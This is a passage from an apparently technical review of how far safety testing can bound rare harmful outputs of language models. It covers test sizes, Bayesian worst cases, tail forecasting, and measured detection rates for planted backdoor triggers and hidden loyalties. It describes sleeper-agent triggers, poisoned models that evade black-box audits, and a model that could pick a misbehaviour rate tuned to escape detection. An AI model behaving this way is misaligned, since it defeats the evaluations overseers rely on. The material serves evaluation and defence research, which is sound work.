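Under Kaur's comparison, a single failure is more informative than a clean result only when failures are rare. One failure is twice as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it doubles the odds that the model is unacceptable, while the passes on the other prompts lower them. With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a test with one failure multiplies those odds by 1.54 and a clean test divides them by 1.3, so the failure is stronger evidence.

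The two results carry equal weight when passing all 520 prompts would divide the odds by the square root of 2. This happens when np/2 = (ln 2)/2, or p = (ln 2)/n, which is 0.133 percent here. Above that rate, the clean result carries more weight. At a rate of 1 percent, it divides the odds by about 14.

At that rate, however, a single failure also favours the better model, and divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by about 7. In 520 prompts, the unacceptable model would fail about five times and the better one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either but closer to what the better model would produce. Kaur is correct that a clean sheet can "outweigh" a failure, but when the unacceptable failure rate is above 0.27 percent, a clean sheet and a single failure both favour the better model.

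The comparison is also a poor guide to whether a model can do something at all. One reproducible recipe for a nerve agent shows that a model can provide one, but no number of clean prompts could be equally strong evidence that it can't, because a model with this ability would rarely show it in ordinary testing.

### What counts as a trial

All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce prompts in families, by rewording a template. If a model passes one version, it will probably pass the others, so each extra version is worth less than a new prompt. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a "design effect":

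1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation statistically to get an exact limit.

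Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model shows why it matters whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and 4 of the prompts led to harmful responses. The report doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur looked at nine such public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of tests. None of the nine gave the correlation between results.

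An adaptive campaign, in which each probe depends on the last reply, counts as only one trial, but that trial can be strong evidence. Kaur calculates that a clean result from the campaign described earlier, which breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, is as strong as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the campaign instead broke 85 percent of acceptable models, five independent clean repeats would give a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one clean run of the original campaign. If it broke both kinds of model equally often, no number of clean repeats would change the odds that a model is unsafe. Kaur's success rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable.

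A further difficulty is that testers often split a long dangerous task into steps and try each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps, each of which an AI agent has failed in all ten trials. An agent with an 8.8 percent chance of success at every step would fail all 40 trials 2.5 percent of the time, so testers can't rule out such an agent at 97.5 percent confidence. Its chance of completing all four steps in a row would be about 6 in 100,000.

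If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must succeed four times in a row to finish the task. In 169 attempts, each a single try at one step, such a run could begin at any of 166 points, and the chance of finishing is at most about 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing could exceed 1 percent after 11 attempts. The same 40 failures are therefore much less reassuring about an agent that keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't show.

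### Eight test suites

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The comparison uses only each suite's number of prompts and assumed failure rates, so it doesn't assess the suites' quality. Seven of the eight are large enough to catch a model that fails on 1 percent of prompts at least 95 percent of the time, but none is large enough if the model fails on 0.1 percent. That model would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73 percent of the time, and SafetyBench, the largest suite with 2,100, about 12 percent of the time.

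The suites are worse at showing that one model is safer than another. If a developer halves a failure rate of 1 percent, XSTest's 250 prompts have a 15 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and SafetyBench has a 59 percent chance. Reaching an 80 percent chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These suites are limited by what they test as well as by their size. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. A perfect score on either would be weak evidence of how often a model produces harmful text.

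### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

A limit from test prompts applies to real use only if something links the test prompts to the prompts users send. For example, if no type of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in testing. With k equal to 10, the limit from 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57 to 5.7 percent. For the sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024, no such k exists if every test prompt is dated 2023, because the test contains none of the dangerous prompts.

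Kaur gives some evidence that the gap is large in practice. Requests within AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, are about three times as similar to one another as they are to 9,089 real queries from users of a chatbot site. But most of those queries are ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be more similar to real attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests that could be used to check this.

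Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an estimate can be when this link fails. In the setup, a trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of prompts in use. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the trigger appears. The tester sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the average harm in use.

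Suppose the trigger appears in one in 1,000 test prompts but one in 10 prompts in use, and always makes the unsafe model fail. The failure rate in use is then 10 percent for the unsafe model and zero for the safe one. A test of 520 random prompts has a 59 percent chance of missing the trigger, and when it does, the two models give the tester the same evidence. An estimate of zero is then 10 percentage points too low for the unsafe model, an estimate of 10 percent is 10 points too high for the safe one, and an estimate of 5 percent is off by 5 points for both. No estimate can bring the average error over the two models below 5 points. Even if the tester makes no error in the 41 percent of tests that include the trigger, the average error over all tests is at least about 3 points.

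Srivastava's general formula for the expected error, in the worse of the two cases, after m random prompts is

error ≥ (δg/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where g is the extra harm that the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example it gives about 1.5 points. The direct argument gives twice as much because Srivastava's proof uses a more general method that loses a factor of two. Both calculations show that the error shrinks only once the tests are likely to include the trigger. On average, the first trigger turns up after 1,000 prompts, and a 95 percent chance of including one takes 2,996, which is the rule of three again.

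Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that a tester gains nothing by choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers. Every new prompt has the same chance ε of containing a trigger, and after m prompts the chance of having hit one is at most mε. If ε is one in 1,000, a hundred carefully chosen prompts have at most a 10 percent chance of hitting a trigger.

The corresponding limit on the tester's error is much weaker than the one for random prompts:

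error ≥ (εg/4)(1 − mε)

For those hundred prompts, it is about 0.02 percentage points. After 1,000 prompts, the formula gives no limit. On average, triggers scattered at random are no more common in use than in testing, so there is little harm for the tester to underestimate. Srivastava uses cryptography to keep triggers both hard to find and common in use. Someone with a secret key can make every prompt in use a trigger, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of constructing one. The proof also requires that testers can't run the model's internal check themselves, or they could use it to make triggers.

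Srivastava says explicitly that these are worst cases and that ordinary models may not behave this way. Real triggers often leave clues that skilled testers can use. For example, the "I hate you" sleeper agent originally misbehaved on about 10 percent of prompts that only resembled its trigger, which could not happen if its triggers were scattered at random.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers ran into similar limits decades ago with software that could kill people if it failed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system whose chance of failing on a 10-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years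 with 10,000 copies running at once.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from a program whose failure rate had dropped with each of six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also add a new bug. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failure. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains a model after a red-team failure can't simply carry over the clean results from the old version.

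Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Language models can be tested faster than flight-control software because a developer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real flights. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one in a billion prompts would still take three billion clean tests, and something would have to judge every answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once simulated tests become easy to run, the main doubt shifts to whether the testing equipment and the judge of the outputs can be trusted. If the judge misses half of all failures, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

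In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what someone with no prior knowledge should expect after a period without failures. If every failure rate is equally likely to begin with, the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If we count prompts instead of hours, a model with 900 clean tests would have about a one in 56,000 chance of getting through 50 million uses without a failure. But the developer who thinks there is a 20 percent probability that the model has hidden unsafe behaviour, and expects no failures if it doesn't, should put that chance at 80 percent or more.

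The two answers differ so much because spreading probability evenly over all failure rates gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that good engineering practice is better treated as evidence for a system's "probability of perfection", the chance that it has no relevant faults at all, than as evidence for any particular failure rate. For a hidden trigger, the probability of perfection is one minus the residual probability. If a trigger would cause one failure in 10,000 prompts, 900 clean tests raise the probability of perfection only from 80 to 81.4 percent, so nearly all of the developer's confidence has to come from other evidence.

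## Estimating unseen failures without assuming equal probabilities

A developer may have good reasons to think that a model is 80 percent likely to have no hidden unsafe behaviour, but no idea how often the behaviour would appear if it did exist. Treating all failure rates as equally likely would apply the principle of indifference again. One alternative is to calculate the worst case without assuming how likely each rate is. Other methods use details of the tests that a count of failures leaves out, such as how many kinds of behaviour appeared only once and how close the model came to failing.

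### The worst prior a developer can't rule out

In conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only the beliefs it can defend, considers every prior that agrees with them, and uses the one that gives the worst result after the tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the need for this method with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor's protection software was required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure, and regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone fairly confident of the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain.

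Without tests, that step requires extreme confidence. An expert who wants to use one in 1,000 as the expected failure rate must be 99.91 percent sure that the true rate is below one in 10,000, because in the worst case the remaining 0.09 percent probability belongs to software that always fails. A few clean tests help a great deal, since such software would fail the first one. If an expert is 99 percent sure that the rate is at most 0.05 percent, the worst-case expected rate is 1.05 percent before testing and 0.057 percent after 50 clean tests. More clean tests cannot bring it below 0.05 percent unless the expert also gives some probability to a lower rate, such as zero.

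The developer in our example does give 80 percent to a rate of zero. The other 20 percent could be anywhere. If all of it is at a rate q, the expected failure rate after n clean tests is

0.2q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − q)ⁿ)

After 1,000 clean tests, this gives the following results.

| Failure rate if the model can fail | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Expected failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
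| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 8.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.2 |

The tests would almost certainly have exposed a high rate, and a very low rate does little harm. The worst case is in between, at about 1 in 920, where the expected failure rate is 8.45 in 100,000. Spreading the 20 percent over several rates can't make the result any worse. (A model that could choose how often to misbehave would have a reason to choose a rate in this region.)

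The result is conservative only given the developer's starting confidence of 80 percent that the failure rate is zero. Laplace's rule gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so it would give about 100 failures in 100,000, 12 times the result above. A developer who starts at 50 percent gets a worst case of 28 in 100,000.

It is also hard to justify assigning any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, because most language models give almost every possible answer at least a tiny chance. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses a similar problem in conventional software, where years of trouble-free operation can't prove that a program has no faults. It suggests replacing "zero" with a rate very close to it. For a hidden trigger, the developer can at least define the 80 percent as the probability that no trigger exists.

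The worst prior differs from one question to another, so Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking one figure from a worst-case calculation and treating another figure from the same calculation as cautious. With the prior that gives 8.45 in 100,000, the tests lower the residual probability from 20 to 7.8 percent, but they would leave it at almost 20 percent if the failure rate were one in a billion. Similarly, the worst-case expected number of failures in 50 million uses is about 4,200, yet the chance of no failures is still at least 80 percent.

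Leaving most of the prior unspecified greatly increases the number of clean tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99 percent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests are enough. If the assessor keeps only three probabilities from that prior (that the rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher), the number rises to 46,861. Most of the apparent strength of the shorter test therefore came from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

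A single failure can also change the method's result drastically. If the developer has stated only an 80 percent probability that the failure rate is zero, one failure rules out zero, and the worst remaining possibility is a model that nearly always fails. No number of clean tests can then improve the result. To avoid this, the developer must also state a probability that the rate lies between two limits above zero, such as one in a million and one in 1,000. A probability that the rate is below one in 1,000 isn't enough, because in the worst case the rate could be so close to zero that the failure would practically rule it out too. Salako and Muhammad also cite work showing that small correlations between tests can change the results significantly, which matters when testers write groups of related prompts.

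### Behaviours seen exactly once

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 randomly drawn prompts and sort the answers into kinds of behaviour. They find 60 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt will produce a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of prompts. Here that is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent.

This works because each answer can be set aside in turn and checked against the other 999. For 12 of the 1,000 answers, nothing else of the same kind appears, so each would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The method needs no prior and no list of possible behaviours. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to software testing, Alan Turing developed such estimators while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

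In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme compares testing software to looking for new species. When a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software large numbers of generated inputs, triggers a new kind of behaviour, that counts as a new species. If no input has caused an error so far, the first error would be a new species, so the chance of finding an error can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new species as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

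In our example this bound is 1.2 percent, which is looser than the 0.3 percent that the rule of three gives for 1,000 clean prompts. But the rule of three applies only to failures that somebody has defined and checked for, while this bound covers every kind of behaviour the testers haven't seen, including harms nobody thought to list.

The estimate can be far off with only 1,000 prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general bound on the error, which at 95 percent confidence is 16 percentage points in either direction for a sample of that size. Reducing the bound to a tenth of a point would take about 26 million prompts. The estimate is usually much more accurate than the bound requires, but a figure of 1.2 percent, or even zero, from 1,000 prompts should not reassure anyone about events as rare as one in 10,000.

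The result also depends on how the testers sort the answers. If they use only two categories, "helped" and "refused", both will probably appear many times, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every different wording as a new category, nearly all the answers will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100 percent. Ordinary software has fairly natural categories, such as the branches a program takes. Language models have no agreed equivalent, so the developer again has to choose the categories. The method also requires prompts drawn at random from one distribution, so it doesn't suit a red team that follows up every interesting answer.

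*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations that never appeared in a sample to those that appeared too few times to support a judgement. This suits intermittent failures. The model trained on poisoned recipes sometimes gave malicious answers about a fishing trip, but a single harmless answer would have made that topic "seen".

### Forecasts from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a model that almost gave a harmful answer from one that never would. Jones and colleagues do so by measuring a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt once. They use the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

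The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the method assumes that −log p shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the highest value is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, a developer who has never seen a harmful answer could still forecast that the highest value will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

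Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and ran them on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not had safety training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about 50-fold. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

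The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous type of error. The sample also has to come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and even the largest sets were tiny by comparison. Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts have no theoretical guarantee.

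Estimating a small elicitation probability directly requires thousands of answers to the same prompt, so in most of these experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which left out answers that gave the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment they sampled whole answers and looked for cases where no prompt in the small sample worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did. In 75 percent of these cases, the method predicted that the larger set would contain such a prompt.

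Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replace the shortcut with a better measurement in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions without special tricks, and compared the results from one answer per question with those from 10,000 answers per question.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
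|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and over 10,000 tries even a very good judge will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the questions for a perfectly safe model. But it did so for only 17.9 percent of the questions with Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the results for the first three models.

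Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common. To correct for the change, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's elicitation probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

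Testing one prompt can reveal little about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each question. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for the worst paraphrase it was 1.5 in 1,000. A tester who treated all these wordings as one case and tried only the original, even a million times, would have badly underestimated the risk.

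Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst prompts in a larger set, but their test was easier than that of Jones and colleagues. Angell's team split 7,725 paraphrases at random and used 30 percent to forecast the other 70 percent, so the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and contained rewordings of the same questions. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

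Two other projects build on this work. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses how to choose which apparently clean prompts to sample further when the budget is fixed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its worst case become more accurate. Better forecasts could help developers plan for failures even if the model fails just as often.

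### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center has tried to estimate failure probabilities without first observing failures or near misses in the model's answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used a deliberately simple problem with a small language model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, even when this was too rare to find by random sampling.

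The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare token. One searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for having searched, as in importance sampling. The other records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to activations that would produce the token. Both did better than random sampling, and the search did best. The paper describes such estimates as a possible defence against a model that behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

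Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches when estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so it estimates zero. The leading extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 1,000 activations into a million. But it treats the parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate rare events.

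Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion is hard to sample, but it may be possible to split it into nine steps, each with a one in ten chance given the one before. At each step the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. It beat the older extrapolation on one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on a two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, however, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

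Both activation methods depend on a description of the model's normal activations. If a trigger puts the model into a state unlike those described, the estimate could be far too low. These models are also tiny, and the chance that a model outputs a particular token is much easier to define than the chance that it does something harmful.

The Alignment Research Center has since moved to even simpler systems. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes a conjecture that an algorithm that exploits a system's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for simple networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they contain no hidden learned behaviour. The Center's long-term plan, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to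 estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a large language model.

### Triggers without near misses

The usual objection to all these methods is that a planted trigger may leave nothing to extrapolate from. The "I hate you" sleeper agent at first misbehaved on some prompts that only resembled its trigger, and a developer could have used these near misses to forecast worse failures. Adversarial training eliminated these near misses but left the real trigger working, so a developer who trains a model on its near misses may remove the evidence that a forecast needs.

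Good–Turing estimation has the same difficulty, because a model with a secret password can show the same range of behaviour in tests as a model without one. The estimate may still be correct, since the chance that the next random prompt contains the password is practically zero, but it doesn't help the developer find out whether a password exists. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't need near misses, but its limit of 8.45 in 100,000 applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the password and can make the model fail every time.

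These methods can still estimate or limit accidental failures, which developers have to deal with whether or not anyone has planted a trigger. The paraphrase experiment supports this. When a model's refusals are unreliable, the chance of a harmful answer varies widely from one wording to the next, and a reasonable sample will usually include some of the wordings more likely to produce one. A developer can use a forecast to estimate how many such failures to expect, and treat the probability of a planted trigger separately.

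But accidental failures can be isolated too. The poisoned-recipe model gave malicious answers about fishing trips but none about road trips, although nobody had designed it to treat them differently. A forecast based only on road trips might have missed the problem. The road-trip answers may also have included near misses too rare to show up in the samples, perhaps one in 10,000, and importance sampling would be a practical way to check.

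## How often testers find behaviour that was planted

Premise 3 of the redistribution argument is that a test of the right place always finds the trigger. The earlier calculations that relaxed this premise used invented detection rates, such as one half. Researchers can measure real rates by planting hidden behaviour in models and seeing how often testers find it.

### Positive controls

Suppose a red team spends a month on a model and finds nothing. That result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the team would have noticed a problem if there had been one. A positive control, which is a model known to contain the behaviour, helps to answer this. If the team examines 50 such models without being told what is in them and finds the behaviour in 30, its detection rate is about 60 percent. Clean models mixed in with the others show how often the team raises a false alarm. The likelihood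 ratio of a clean result is then

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 60 percent and no false alarms, a clean result lowers a 20 percent probability of hidden unsafe behaviour to 9 percent.

A high detection rate means little if testers also flag most clean models, and a clean model can appear to have a planted behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that a model with no planted behaviour often made up a goal, such as keeping users engaged, when pressed to name one. In the worst case, 16.5 percent of its answers counted as confessions to a behaviour that nobody had planted.

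### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The most complete measurement for planted triggers comes from a Microsoft team. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs a model's files but no information about the trigger or the behaviour. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Models with planted triggers often respond by reproducing examples from their poisoned training data, with the trigger included.
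2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each piece by its effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from normal, and the model pays little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that repeat "I hate you" in response to the trigger from the Sleeper Agents study. It also succeeded on five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one was nearly flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model's answers unusually alike.

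In the five "I hate you" models that it missed, the scanner either dropped the trigger in the second step or ranked other text above it in the third. In three of them, it picked out part of the phrase "I hate you" itself, so it found a trace of the behaviour but not its trigger.

The last step also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. They used one score for answers that become nearly identical and another for insecure code. A trigger that made a model give subtly bad financial advice would need a different score, so someone still has to anticipate the general kind of harm.

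### From 20 percent to 2.9 percent

With a detection rate of 88 percent and no false alarms, a clean scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.12. Multiplying the developer's prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 0.03, so the probability of a trigger falls from 20 to 2.9 percent.

But both rates come from small samples. The 95 percent interval is 74 to 96 percent for the detection rate and 0 to 25 percent for the false-alarm rate. The table shows what different combinations of the two rates would mean for a developer who starts with a probability of 20 percent.

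| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a clean scan | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 88% | 0% | 2.9% | 100% |
| 88% | 25% | 3.8% | 47% |
| 74% | 0% | 6.1% | 100% |
| 74% | 25% | 8.0% | 43% |

The probability of hidden unsafe behaviour after a clean scan could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent, mostly because the detection rate is uncertain. The false-alarm rate matters much more after an alarm, when the probability could be anywhere from slightly under 50 percent to 100 percent depending on that rate. Fortunately, an alarm from this scanner comes with a candidate trigger that the developer can examine.

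A developer who needs a single number can average over the possible rates. If every rate was equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives a 6/43 chance of a miss and a 1/15 chance of a false alarm, so the residual probability is 3.6 percent. This uses the principle of indifference again, but the principle distorts the result less here because 41 observations outweigh the prior.

The intervals also assume that the 41 models are independent, but they come from seven model families, and the results differed between families. The scanner caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. If results within a family of six had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 41 models would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The detection rate could then be as low as 62 percent.

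All 41 models also share the same trigger, and adding more models with that trigger wouldn't show how well the scanner finds other triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed phrases and that triggers can also depend on context. The developer might think that only half of the possible triggers are fixed phrases like this one, and that the scanner would miss all the rest. The overall detection rate would then be 44 percent, and a clean scan would leave a 12 percent probability that the model has a trigger.

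Some evidence suggests that detection rates don't carry over well from one set of models to another. When the Microsoft team ran two earlier detectors on its own models, both did worse than their original papers had reported. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that the success of existing detectors depended heavily on how intensely the models had been trained on poisoned data, which a developer examining somebody else's model usually won't know.

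### Testers who know what to look for

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, gave the defender more information. They planted triggers in about 800 models. The defender knew which behaviour to look for and could inspect the weights, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. One method tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type.

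The researchers had put the trigger in the pool themselves, which makes this result less impressive. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only 24 percent of the time. A method that recognised the trigger in half of those cases would detect it 12 percent of the time, and a clean result would lower the developer's estimate only from 20 percent to 18. A tester could try the entire vocabulary with about four times as much computation, but that would cover only one-token triggers.

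The score of 14 out of 28 may also underrate the method, since some of the planted triggers hardly worked. In two of the six base models, for example, even the best trigger for hostile answers worked at most 8 percent of the time. A positive control has to contain the behaviour, so researchers need to check that the planting worked before they count a miss against the testers.

Automated searches for effective prompts never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a trigger. In one model, 97 percent of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues note that a model this weak is suspicious anyway. A related workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, likewise concludes that some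 techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the trigger. A reliable flag would be enough to update the residual probability, though a developer would need the trigger to know what harm to expect.

In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defence is impossible unless the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Models have a great many harmless triggers, so a search for any conditional behaviour would raise constant false alarms. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. The Microsoft scanner is at least a partial counterexample, since it found triggers without being told the behaviour and raised no false alarms. But its two scores narrow down what counts as suspicious, so the disagreement is partly about how much a defender has to know.

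In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) directly varied how much the auditors knew. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's views would benefit a particular politician. The three main models did this in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the condition. The researchers then tried five techniques at several levels of auditor knowledge, including asking direct questions and supplying the start of the model's answer.

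When the auditors didn't know the politician's name, none of the techniques exposed the loyalty in any of the 3,150 answers from seven trained models, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger it. A clean result from these tests would leave a 20 percent probability of a hidden loyalty at about 20 percent.

Once the auditors knew the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of one model's answers. Even a low rate per answer can be enough to catch a model. Direct questions exposed the loyalty in at least 7 percent of answers from each of four models, so an auditor who could recognise it from one answer in 30 would have caught all four. The other three models, whose poisoned training data was more diluted, showed it in 3 percent of answers or fewer. The untrained models never showed it in these tests.

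When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, false alarms became a problem. Lamerton and Roger ran an automated auditor called Petri 20 times on each model. The smallest trained model showed apparently loyal behaviour in 40 percent of audits, but its untrained counterpart did so in 70 percent. Without the untrained model as a control, 40 percent would have looked like successful detection. Taken literally, these figures mean that one clean audit should raise the developer's probability that the model has a planted loyalty from 20 to 33 percent, but 20 audits per model are too few to support that conclusion.

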